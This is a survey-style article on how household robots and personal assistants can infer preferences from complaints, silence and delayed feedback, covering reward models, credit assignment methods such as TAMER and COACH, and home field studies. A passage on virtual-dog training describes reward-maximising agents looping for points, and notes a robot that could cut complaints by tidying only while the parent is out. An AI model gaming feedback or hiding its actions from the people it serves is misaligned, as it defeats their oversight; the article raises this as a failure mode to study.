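# How household robots and personal assistants can learn preferences from complaints

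## What must an agent work out when someone at home complains?

Most research on how household robots and software assistants learn what people want from feedback deals with deliberate, structured feedback, such as a demonstration, a rating or a choice between two options. At home, people complain. A complaint expresses dissatisfaction, but it may leave out what was wrong, who did it and what should change. The robots are only now reaching homes, and they are not yet dependable. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that humanoids from the company Figure finished 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as tidying living rooms and making beds.

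Suppose a household robot moves the spice jars from the kitchen counter to a cupboard at 5 pm on Tuesday. At 5 pm on Thursday, the robot leaves the post in a pile in the kitchen, and a teenager leaves dirty dishes there. At 9 pm, a parent comes home from a hard day and says, "This kitchen is a joke. I can't find anything."

The robot has to settle several questions before it can tell whether the obvious fix, putting the jars back on the counter, is the right one.

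An agent must work out whether a complaint concerns the robot at all. Suppose a parent comes home from a hard day to a teenager's dirty dishes and says, "This kitchen is a joke. I can't find anything." The robot caused neither the dishes nor the hard day. Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras (2019), in *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media*, follow linguists in defining a complaint by a breach of the speaker's expectations, which separates it from mere negative feeling. They count a polite tweet about a necklace that had not arrived as a complaint, but "You suck" as only an insult, because readers can't tell which expectation was breached. By that test, "I can't find anything" is a complaint, while "This kitchen is a joke" is closer to an insult. The agent must also work out what the speaker wants. People who complain directly to the responsible party usually want a repair,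 but the parent addressed nobody. *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media* (2021) collects linguists' scales of complaint, which range from remarks below the level of reproach to accusation and threat, and allow for speakers who only imply what went wrong. A listener can also catch every word and still mistake what the speaker is doing with them. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) traces this failure to speech-act theory. The parent could be asking for help, blaming someone or letting off steam.

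If the remark does concern the robot, the robot must decide which of its actions the parent meant, a problem researchers call credit assignment. The post has been in its pile for four hours and the jars have been in the cupboard for 52, but the jars fit "can't find" much better. An agent can assign a probability to each candidate. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation step that turns any raw signal into a target (the behaviour that the feedback is about) and a value (how good or bad it was). A target can be as small as placing one object or as large as cleaning a whole room. The paper's example of a simple translator for speech is a sentiment classifier, which labels words as positive, neutral or negative. Given the parent's remark, it would presumably return a value of −1 but no target.

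Even if the robot concludes that the complaint is about the jars, it still doesn't know what it did wrong. The parent may want the jars in sight, may dislike that particular cupboard, or may only have wanted the robot to mention the move. The robot should act differently on Friday depending on which explanation is right.

The agent must also work out the lesson's scope, meaning the situations in which it should apply. The lesson might cover only spice jars, everything the parent cooks with, or every object in the house. It may apply to this parent but not to the other adult, and it may stop applying when the family buys a spice rack. *RLVF* (2024), which deals with verbal feedback to language models, divides cases into those in scope, where behaviour should change, and those out of scope, where it should stay the same. An agent overcorrects when it changes its behaviour more than the complaint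 warranted. A robot applies the lesson too widely if it refuses to move any object in any room, too strongly if it keeps the jars in view even when they crowd the hob, and for too long if it still lines them up on the counter beside the new spice rack.

The robot could also ask, "Do you mean the spice jars?" The answer might settle most of this within seconds, but the question would interrupt a tired person at nine in the evening. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, count repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations as a burden that builds up even when an assistant does every task correctly.

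### Preferences, rewards and features

What the robot needs to learn is a preference, meaning a person's lasting ordering of outcomes or ways of doing things. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, assume that a person has a consistent ordering over everything that the person and the robot might do together. The robot cannot observe this ordering and has to infer it. To make the inference manageable, roboticists write the preference as a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour by how well it fits what the person wants. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use the standard form, a weighted sum of features:

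$$r(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + \theta_N\phi_N(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a stretch of robot behaviour. Each $\phi$ is a feature, a measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about, and each $\theta$ is the weight the person gives that feature. The robot can measure the features, but only the person knows the weights. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the force the person has to apply, so the robot scores best when nobody needs to correct it.

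A toy model of the kitchen needs only two features: whether the counter is clear and whether the jars are visible. Storing the jars in the cupboard scores 1 for the clear counter and 0 for visibility, while leaving them out scores 0 and 1. If the robot gives the clear counter a weight of 3 and visibility a weight of 1, storing the jars scores 2 points higher overall. If the parent's weights are the reverse, leaving them out scores 2 points higher. In this model, the complaint is evidence that the robot has the wrong weights.

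The picture can only include what the designer put into it, though. Bobu and colleagues describe a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table. If the robot has no feature for distance to the table, it can misread the person's guidance as being about something else. A robot with no feature for "the parent knows where things are" would have the same trouble here and might conclude that the parent likes cluttered counters.

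The word "lasting" is also hard to apply. Losey and colleagues allow that a person's objective can change from task to task and even from day to day. A change in what someone wants that makes stored preferences wrong is usually called preference drift. A passing bad mood isn't preference drift, but the robot hears the same complaint in both cases.

### The noisily rational model

To get from what people do to what they want, an agent needs an assumption about how the two connect. The usual one is the noisily rational model: people usually, but not always, act or speak in line with their preferences, and better-fitting choices are more probable. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave it a general form:

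$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of things the person could have done, and $c$ is the one they did. The function $\psi$, which the paper calls the grounding, maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. This mapping is needed because a reward function can score a robot's path across a room but not a sentence or a shove. The exponentials make an option's probability rise steeply with its reward, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

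The one parameter, $\beta$, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, the person picks at random, so the agent learns nothing from the choice. As $\beta$ grows, the person comes closer to always picking the better option, until a single choice nearly proves which option is better.

In the toy kitchen, the robot's conclusion depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the robot initially gives its own weights and the reverse ones a probability of 50% each. The parent then takes the jars out of the cupboard and puts them back on the counter. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the parent cares more about seeing the jars becomes $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$. So the same action gives a probability of 50% if $\beta$ is 0, 73% if it is 0.5, 88% if it is 1 and 99.8% if it is 3. A designer who sets $\beta$ too high therefore builds in some overcorrection.

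*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for fitting $\beta$ to real data for each type of feedback, instead of using one default as most earlier work did. It warns in particular against overestimating $\beta$. A low value may suit a remark made at the end of a hard day, but it only makes the agent treat the remark as weaker evidence about the kitchen. If the parent is really upset about work, the remark may not be evidence about spice storage at all.

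Jeon and colleagues model reward and punishment, a kind of feedback close to a complaint. People reward and punish robots according to how well the robot did relative to their expectations, so the model treats a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour the robot produced. This is very close to the linguists' breach of expectation. But the calculation needs both behaviours. A robot whose owner presses a "bad" button while watching it has a record of what it was doing, and has to guess only what the owner expected. After the parent's remark, it has to guess both. It also has to guess what else the parent could have done, such as keeping quiet, moving the jars or calling the teenager downstairs. Jeon and colleagues concede that an agent can get such an unobserved set of options wrong and draw worse conclusions.

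### A complaint beside other kinds of feedback

A complaint is mostly evaluative feedback, which conveys only how good or bad something was. Metz and colleagues contrast it with instructive feedback, such as telling the robot to use a different cleaner, and descriptive feedback, such as the rule that a certain kind of wooden surface always needs a special cleaner. Implicit feedback here means a reaction that the person did not intend as teaching, such as a sigh, an interruption or a repeated request. The parent's words are implicit feedback if the parent was only muttering. Metz and colleagues use "implicit" more widely, for any signal that a machine has to interpret before it can use it, including ordinary speech, and they put unintended reactions in a separate class.

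| Feedback | In the kitchen | What the agent learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The parent puts the jars away while the robot watches | A whole way of doing the job that the parent prefers to the alternatives | Which details mattered |
| Choice between two options | The robot shows two layouts and the parent picks one | Which of the two is better | Why, and whether either is any good |
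| Physical correction | The parent pushes the robot's arm away from the cupboard | Which action was wrong, when, and a direction for the change | Which effects of the push the parent intended |
| Complaint | "I can't find anything" | Something fell short, and perhaps in what respect | Who caused it, which action, what to do instead, how widely and for how long |

The first three rows share a mathematical form. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops all as one behaviour, $\xi^+$, that the person prefers to another, $\xi^-$. For a perfectly reliable person each becomes an inequality,

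$$\theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi^+) - \Phi(\xi^-)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features over a whole stretch of behaviour. Every inequality rules out some of the weights that the person might have. A comparison supplies one. A demonstration supplies many, because the person passed over every alternative at every step. A complaint supplies none until the agent has filled in $\xi^+$ and $\xi^-$ by guesswork.

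Even the tidy forms of feedback are incomplete. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes that it is ambiguous whenever several features matter to the task. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a single physical correction changes many features at once. For example, a push away from the cupboard may also change the arm's height and its distance from the parent. If the robot treats all these changes as deliberate, the result is what Losey and colleagues call unintended learning. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, describe physical corrections as tied to the scene but ambiguous in intent, and language as able to express goals but not tied to anything physical. The parent's complaint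 is especially hard to connect to the scene, since "anything" could mean any object in the room.

Still, a complaint carries more information than a −1. Bıyık observes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that people who comment in their own words choose which aspect to comment on, and that this choice is informative. Someone who asks for larger slices of künefe, a syrupy dessert, is probably happy with the amount of syrup. The parent complained about finding things and did not mention dirt, so the problem is more likely to be the jars than the dishes. Bıyık objects to systems that treat every human intervention as the same penalty, because they discard this kind of information. Jeon and colleagues would add that a person's choice to complain rather than switch the robot off is also weak evidence about how bad things are.

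### The same problem in software

A user can't correct a personal assistant that handles messages, files and appointments by pushing its arm, as they could with a kitchen robot, but the assistant has to interpret complaints in the same way. Suppose it files some receipts on Tuesday and leaves an invitation unanswered on Thursday, a colleague double-books a meeting, and in the evening the user types that the week is a mess. The assistant has to work out whether the user is complaining about something it did and, if so, which action they mean, what was wrong with it and how much to change.

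*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) uses one framework for a robot that handles objects and an agent that shops online. In both, the person's preferences are hidden and change over time. The agent keeps a preference memory, a record of what it believes the person wants, and reads it before acting. If the memory has a gap, the agent can notice it and ask. But an entry can also be wrong for the occasion, in which case the agent sees no reason to ask and can correct the entry only after the person reacts. In the paper's example, Kate says she likes Coke. The agent later makes an error of scope by bringing her Coke when she is sleepy, and learns that she prefers tea at such times. On another day it brings her tea after she has moved on to coffee, which is an error of preference drift.

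Li and colleagues index each preference by user, context, aspect of behaviour and time. For example, someone may let an assistant act alone at work but want to approve any message to family. Users rarely state these preferences, and the evidence for them is scattered across reactions in unrelated conversations. Li and colleagues also found that some assistants that keep files of notes on their users apply preferences outside the context they came from.

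Designers of software agents have begun to store the answers to the kitchen questions explicitly. *TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's correction of a coding agent into a rule with a stated scope, which later feedback can revise. *HabitusMem* (2026) records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it. Software has one clear advantage over the robot because it can keep an exact log of everything it did. The log lists the actions the user might be cross about, but it doesn't show which one the user had in mind, or whether the user was cross with the assistant at all.

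## How do people at home complain, and what does silence mean?

The parent in the kitchen complained, but most errors at home probably pass without complaint. An agent that waits for complaints therefore has very little to learn from, and it also has to decide how to interpret silence.

### How often an error draws a complaint

The most detailed counts come from voice assistants. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, put Amazon Echo Dot smart speakers in 15 older adults' homes for four weeks. A recorder beside each speaker started when the speaker's light came on and stopped ten seconds after the light went off. One recorder failed. From the audio and Amazon's logs, the team coded 2,552 exchanges, each a request and a response, and found 632 errors, or about one in four. Some were the user's mistakes, such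 as calling the assistant "Alexis", but in 406 cases the assistant captured the words correctly and still gave a wrong response or none.

People had no vocal reaction to 545 of the 632 errors. After the rest, they said "no" 27 times, interrupted 21 times, laughed 14 times, made ten negative comments, and sighed or shouted three times. The other reactions were neutral or friendly, including a few thanks. An assistant that learned only from negative comments would have received feedback on about one in 63 errors.

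People mostly tried again. Users started the repair after 65% of errors, and the assistant did so after fewer than 5%. One woman who wanted to stop a ringing medicine reminder told the assistant twice that she had taken her medicine, then asked it to cancel "medicine", and finally said "Cancel the alert", which worked. She never complained, but each new attempt was good evidence that the last response had been wrong. Mahmood and colleagues could tell from repairs and reactions together that users had noticed about 80% of the breakdowns.

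How often people reacted aloud also depended on the kind of error. They did so 40% of the time when the assistant activated without being called (though there were only 15 such cases) and 18% of the time when it misunderstood what they wanted. Nobody said anything in the 57 cases where it heard a request and did nothing. If people react to household robots in the same way, the robots will hear more about what they did wrong than about what they failed to do.

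Complaints can also be worded as praise. A man asked about Joe Biden's family, and the assistant answered with a passage about a family of viruses. He congratulated it on "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you". The assistant didn't register the remark, but a sentiment classifier could easily have scored it as praise.

These counts leave out some complaints. The recorder could not catch anything people said over dinner, and in 11 of the 15 homes the participant lived alone and had nobody to complain to. People seem to say much more when they have company. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with cameras but no staff. They programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and it also made some they hadn't programmed. Forty-nine people used it in 39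 sessions and saw 43 errors. People who came alone spoke about three sentences per session, while groups spoke about 69. Groups volunteered information about 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for people on their own.

A robot in a family kitchen may overhear far more criticism than a smart speaker in the home of someone who lives alone, but people will address most of it to each other. In the hallway, people reacted visibly to 42 of the 43 errors but spoke to the robot after only 14% of them. Groups produced about 40 times as much irrelevant talk per minute as people who were alone.

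Smiles were useless as signs of error, because people smiled after 60% of errors but also smiled in 62% of sessions when nothing had gone wrong. Grimaces were rarer but more informative. They followed 21% of errors and appeared in no session when nothing had gone wrong. The clearest sign may have been reaching in to help, which people did after 44% of errors. On average, the first reaction of any kind came 18.8 seconds after the error became visible. The spread was wide, so a few very slow reactions probably account for much of that average. A robot that listened for only ten seconds would still miss those slow reactions.

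Strangers trying a new gadget in a hallway behave differently from a family that has to live with one. In *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) placed a mobile robot with a screen for a face in eight family homes for about four days each. It drove around and reminded people, mostly children, about routines the family had chosen. The evidence comes mainly from interviews at the end, so it shows how people objected but not how often.

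When the robot told one boy it was time for bed, he answered "shut up, robot". This was an explicit complaint, but the robot had done what his mother wanted. Another boy may have objected without saying anything. The robot was supposed to limit his screen time in the living room, and he spent most of the four days upstairs with his iPad, where it couldn't follow. Judged only from the living room, the robot would have seemed to succeed. A third child, who got a screen-time reminder while reading a book with a friend, laughed and told the robot they were reading. Families were also frustrated, mainly with the robot's navigation, but the record of this comes from what they told the researchers after the robot's stay.

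There is little evidence from longer stays. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* that most research on how untrained people teach robots by demonstration still takes place in laboratories with an experimenter present. They plan three visits to a test home for their own study. We can't assume the rates above hold for household robots in general, but they do suggest that direct verbal criticism is a small part of what people do when a machine gets something wrong.

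### Why "always" is not a count

When people do complain, they often exaggerate. Conversation analysts call expressions built on words like "always", "never", "everyone" and "nothing" extreme case formulations. Edwards (2000), in *Extreme case formulations*, credits Pomerantz with identifying them in 1986.

People exaggerate their complaints because a listener can dismiss a complaint as too small to mention. A speaker who expects little sympathy therefore makes the offence or the suffering sound as large as possible. For example, "I can't find anything" is harder to brush off than "I couldn't find the cumin", which invites the reply that it's in the cupboard.

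People also use extreme words to assign blame. They work out who is responsible by comparing cases. If things go missing every time the robot tidies, the fault lies with the robot rather than the parent's memory. "You always hide my things" is therefore largely a claim about who is at fault. A speaker can also use an extreme word to argue that a practice is wrong, as in "Nobody keeps spices up there", which appeals to what everyone else supposedly does.

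All of these uses are overstatements, which the linguist Norrick describes as claims higher or lower on some scale than the facts warrant. They express emotion, and the speaker doesn't mean them literally. An agent can still learn which scale the speaker chose and in which direction they exaggerated. If a parent tells a robot, "You never tell me when you move things," the complaint is good evidence that the parent wants to be told more often, but not that the robot has never told them.

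Suppose the robot moved 40 objects last month and the parent had trouble finding one of them. The parent says, "You always put things where I can't find them." The more sensible reading is that at least one recent placement caused trouble, and that the parent blames the robot and thinks the problem is serious enough to raise. A robot that took "always" literally would conclude that all 40 placements were bad, and might overcorrect by no longer tidying at all. A robot that replied that the true figure was one in 40 would be accurate but would fail to address the complaint.

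A robot should take qualified statements more literally than absolute ones. A single exception refutes "always", so speakers who want to be able to defend their claim tend to say "nearly always" or "mostly". "You nearly always put the scissors in the wrong drawer" is probably closer to a real estimate than the same sentence without "nearly".

The need to justify a complaint also helps explain why so many are indirect. A speaker can justify one by describing what someone did or what the speaker has had to put up with. The parent who said "I can't find anything" described a hardship and left the listener to work out the cause. This suits a speaker who doesn't know who moved the jars, or who knows about the teenager's dishes and doesn't want an argument. But it doesn't tell the robot the cause, which is what it most needs to know.

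### How people teach when they mean to

Field studies show what people do when they aren't trying to teach. In laboratory studies, researchers ask people to train a learner, so they can test what people mean by praise and punishment.

Much of the work on learning from human feedback treats the feedback as a number for the agent to maximise. On that view, a dog stays off the flowerbed because going there brings a scolding. The alternative is to treat feedback as a message, so the dog should work out what its owner is trying to tell it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues call these views reinforcement and communication. They found a task in which the two views lead to different predictions.

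In the first experiment of their 2019 article, 39 people recruited online trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. Each dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right without stepping on the four garden tiles. Participants saw each possible move once, each made by a different dog, and responded on a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats.

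When a trainer rewards every correct step, a dog can collect more reward by never reaching its destination. For example, a trainer might give +1 for each step towards the house or out of the garden and −1 for each step onto a garden tile. The dog can walk three steps along the path, cut back through two garden tiles and step out again at the start. Each lap brings four rewards and two punishments, a net reward of 2, and the dog can repeat it for as long as the training lasts. A dog that maximises reward therefore learns to walk in circles, rather than learning the route as it would if it treated the feedback as a message about which steps are correct.

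Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback containing at least one such profitable loop, even by their own judgement of which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would accept. The large loop just described earned a dog an average of 1.2 points per lap. Ho and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could give only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a shock, and half could use only words. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. The bias towards communication remained in later experiments, where people trained a dog that improved over time, and then algorithms that actually learned from them.

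The experiments in *Punishment* also support this. People expected a punishment that sends a message but does the offender no harm to work as well as one that hurts.

A robot should therefore treat a complaint as information about what the parent wants. If it just tries to reduce complaints, tidying only when the parent is out would work as well as putting the jars back.

In the same experiment, 15 of the 39 participants marked each move as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. They seem to have been judging where the dog was rather than what it had just done. A parent who says "This kitchen is a joke" may likewise be judging the state of the room rather than any particular action. But the participants were paid and had to respond after every move, so they probably judged single moves more carefully than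 people at home would in the evening.

Praise and complaints may also differ in whether they refer to future or past actions. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports that Thomaz and Breazeal found people giving rewards in anticipation of good actions, instead of judging what the agent had just done. Saying "Good robot" as the robot reaches towards the right shelf can encourage it to carry on, but a complaint about lost jars can only be about something that has already happened. An agent that treats both as scores for its latest action will misread some of the praise.

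Loftin and colleagues were mainly interested in people who give no feedback at all. In their online studies, participants trained a virtual dog to chase away rats that arrived from the edges of the screen every two seconds. After each move, they could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted training sessions by whether people gave explicit feedback after more than half of the correct moves, and whether they did so after more than half of the wrong ones.

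| Strategy | What silence suggests | First two studies, 227 sessions | Later paid studies, 519 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: rewards right moves, punishes wrong ones | Little either way | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused: rewards right moves, ignores wrong ones | The move was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused: ignores right moves, punishes wrong ones | The move was right | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive: rarely responds | Little either way | 3 | 10 |

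The volunteers in the first two studies came partly from dog-training communities, where withholding a treat is a standard way to signal a mistake, and 55% of their sessions were reward-focused. The later participants were paid online workers, who earned a bonus if the agent learned well, and 86% of their sessions were balanced. The learner's appearance made much less difference than the group of trainers did. People were balanced in 85% of sessions when the learner looked like a dog and 88% when it looked like a robot.

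Few people in either group used the strategy a household robot's designer might assume, which is to speak up when something is wrong and otherwise keep quiet. But people don't have to train a household robot in one sitting, and they don't earn a bonus for it. The older adults with smart speakers weren't punishment-focused by the same standard, since they reacted aloud to fewer than one error in seven.

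### When silence counts as approval

The trainer in Loftin and colleagues' model first judges whether an action was right, and makes a mistake in this judgement with probability $\varepsilon$. If the action seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^+$. If it seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^-$. This gives

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^+ + \varepsilon\,\mu^-$$

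$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\,\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu^-$$

The meaning of silence depends on whether the trainer is more likely to stay silent after a correct action (probability $\mu^+$) or a wrong one (probability $\mu^-$). For a reward-focused trainer, $\mu^+$ might be 0.1 and $\mu^-$ 0.9, so silence usually follows a wrong action. For a punishment-focused trainer, the values are reversed. If they are equal, silence carries no information and the agent should ignore it.

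An agent that assumes the wrong feedback strategy will mistake silent approval for disapproval, or the reverse. Loftin and colleagues warn that this can severely damage learning, and they offer a second algorithm that infers the trainer's strategy during training. In situations where explicit feedback has already established the right action, it compares how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions. An earlier paper on the same approach, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that interpreting silence accurately can make learning significantly faster. Bıyık describes more recent methods for robots that also model both when people intervene and when they don't.

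The household case is simpler in one respect, because people rarely comment on work that is merely fine. Assume that they never do, and that they don't mistake good work for bad. Let $q$ be the probability that an error would have drawn a complaint the robot could detect. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong})} = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

Silence is evidence of satisfaction only to the extent that an error would have drawn a complaint. If $q$ is 0, the ratio is 1 and silence is no evidence at all, but as $q$ approaches 1, silence becomes nearly proof that all is well. If the older adults' speakers recognised only negative comments, at ten per 632 errors, the ratio would be 1.02. If they also recognised every reaction and retry that Mahmood and colleagues did, it would be about 5. Teaching the agent to recognise repeated requests and other repairs can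 therefore make silence much stronger evidence, without anyone having to complain more.

For a robot that works while people are out, $q$ may be far lower than for a smart speaker that has just answered a question. The person has to notice the error, mind it, think it worth mentioning, and complain where the robot can hear. The parent had no reason to object to the missing jars until it was time to cook. If that was on Thursday, the silence on Wednesday was no evidence of approval, however many hours of it the robot recorded. Likewise, a thermostat would be wrong to count an untouched dial as approval while everyone was away.

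Xu and colleagues report that in four of the eight homes, the robot failed to dock with its charger and its battery ran down. The families often didn't notice until much later, and then they were annoyed. If the robot had taken their silence in the meantime as approval, it would have been learning from a period when it wasn't working.

Giving up is harder to detect, because the person knows about the error but has stopped expecting anything better. When Mahmood and colleagues grouped each error with the failed retries that followed it, they counted 346 problems. Users didn't retry at all in 108 of these and gave up on another 43 after one failed retry. In the hallway, 13 sessions contained more than one robot error, and in six of them people turned to their phones, read the consent forms or walked away. Long and Chilton interviewed 15 smart-speaker users (*Challenges and Opportunities for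 the Design of Smart Speakers*, 2023) and concluded that even small annoyances, such as a misunderstood command or a device that talks too much, lead people to stop using their speakers.

Once the agent's failures have made someone give up, $q$ falls towards zero, and their silence looks the same as contentment. Use may distinguish the two, since a satisfied person keeps asking for things, while a person who has given up on reminders stops setting them. But a drop in use doesn't always mean someone has given up. Families generally start interacting less with a robot soon after it arrives, as Xu and colleagues note from earlier studies, and some of that decline is just the novelty wearing off.

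People also stay silent when they have got used to how things are, which falls somewhere between approval and resignation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* argues that people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than what the agent usually does. Praise then fades as good work becomes normal, and no feedback means roughly "as usual". The coffee robot's returning customers behaved a little like this. Three of the seven reacted visibly when the robot completed a step it had previously botched, one with "oh it worked this time". On this account, a parent's silence about a cupboard that has been badly arranged for months shows that the robot has not made it worse, but is little evidence of whether the parent likes the arrangement.

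An agent can estimate $q$ for each person from how they respond to errors it can detect itself. If the parent says nothing after seeing the robot drop a cup and spill a bag of rice, their silence about the jars is only weak evidence that the jars are in the right place. If the teenager protests at every dropped sock, the teenager's silence is stronger evidence. However, the errors a robot can detect by itself, such as a smashed cup, tend to be obvious, and people are probably quicker to mention them than a jar on the wrong shelf. The estimate of $q$ will therefore usually be too high, and the robot will overestimate how strongly silence indicates approval.

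## Which action was the complaint about?

When somebody complains, the agent has to work out which action the complaint is about. Most research on this problem assumes a trainer who watches the agent and presses a button, and even that trainer's feedback always comes a little late. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi add in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the feedback may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence.

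### Feedback that arrives seconds late

The standard early method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes it as a way for people who can't program to train an agent by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent learns a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, of how the trainer would rate action $a$ in situation $s$, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent doesn't plan ahead. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects, so the rating can serve as a direct label on what the agent has just done.

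The hard part is "just". In a fast task, the agent may have taken several more actions before the trainer's finger reaches the key. TAMER handles this with a probability distribution, $f$, over how long people take to respond. Counting time backwards from the key press, suppose step $i$ began $t_i$ seconds ago and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds ago. Its share of the credit is

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx,$$

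which is the probability that the trainer meant that step. The shares add up to 1.

One of the test tasks was Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car took an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that people respond after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a trainer presses "bad" at the end of a step, that step gets no blame, because the trainer would not have had time to react to it. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

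The agent then blends the features of these steps in proportion to their credit. It adjusts its model according to how far the trainer's rating, $h$, was from the rating it had predicted for the blend:

$$\bar\phi = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w\cdot\bar\phi\big)\,\bar\phi$$

$\phi_i$ stands for the features of step $i$, $w$ for the weights in the model, and $\alpha$ for how much the model changes after each rating. If no rating arrives, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

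Nineteen people trained agents on Mountain Car, and nine people trained them on Tetris. The Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when most rival methods had learned little or nothing. Some of those methods did far better after thousands of games.

TAMER's formula assumes that each rating refers to exactly one step. Knox and Stone expect little harm when this is wrong, because the credit is spread over neighbouring steps. Repetition probably helps too. A step may wrongly get some of the blame for one key press but not for the next, so the errors tend to cancel over hundreds of presses. A household that complains once a week gives too little feedback for this to happen.

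Later versions widened the window slightly. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent to play a bowling video game from 15 minutes of feedback, applying each piece of feedback only to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. With such a window, the robot could learn nothing about the jars from the parent's remark about the kitchen. Worse, if the robot was wiping the table when the parent spoke, it would treat the remark as a complaint about the wiping alone.

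COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, instead uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions. Each action's weight is multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 at every step, so an action $k$ steps back has weight $\lambda^k$ when feedback arrives. The researchers tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They shifted all feedback back six steps, about 0.2 seconds, to allow for reaction time.

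The robot had two traces. The trainer's ordinary ratings of +1 and −1 used a $\lambda$ of 0.95, which halves an action's weight about every 0.45 seconds. A special rating of +4 used 0.9999, which halves it about every 3.8 minutes. With the long trace, the trainer could lead the robot to a cylinder by making it follow a ball, and then reward the whole manoeuvre at once. Blame had no long trace, so a trainer who disliked something from two minutes earlier had no way to tell the robot.

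These settings don't carry over between tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) needed a delay of just over one second for its task and trainers. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three common kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

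In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when an agent ignores the delay. They used programs instead of human trainers so that they could control the delay exactly. An agent moved through a maze, and the program rated each move as good if it brought the agent closer to the goal and bad if it didn't. In the delayed condition, 30% of the ratings arrived at once, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late.

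An agent that added the ratings to its ordinary reward learned better than an agent without feedback when the ratings were prompt, but not when they were late and it treated them as prompt. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring delay can make feedback have a "negative" effect overall, but in these maze results it only removed the benefit. Their own agent, which they also trained through facial expressions, assumed that all three delays were equally likely. That assumption was wrong, but close enough for the agent to outperform the others.

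A rough guess about delay works poorly when it covers a long window of actions. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied people who take over from a simulated car when it drives badly. People may step in late because they are distracted, because small errors take time to show, or because they trust the car to recover. When the researchers labelled all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, the car learned poorly, presumably because many of those steps had been fine.

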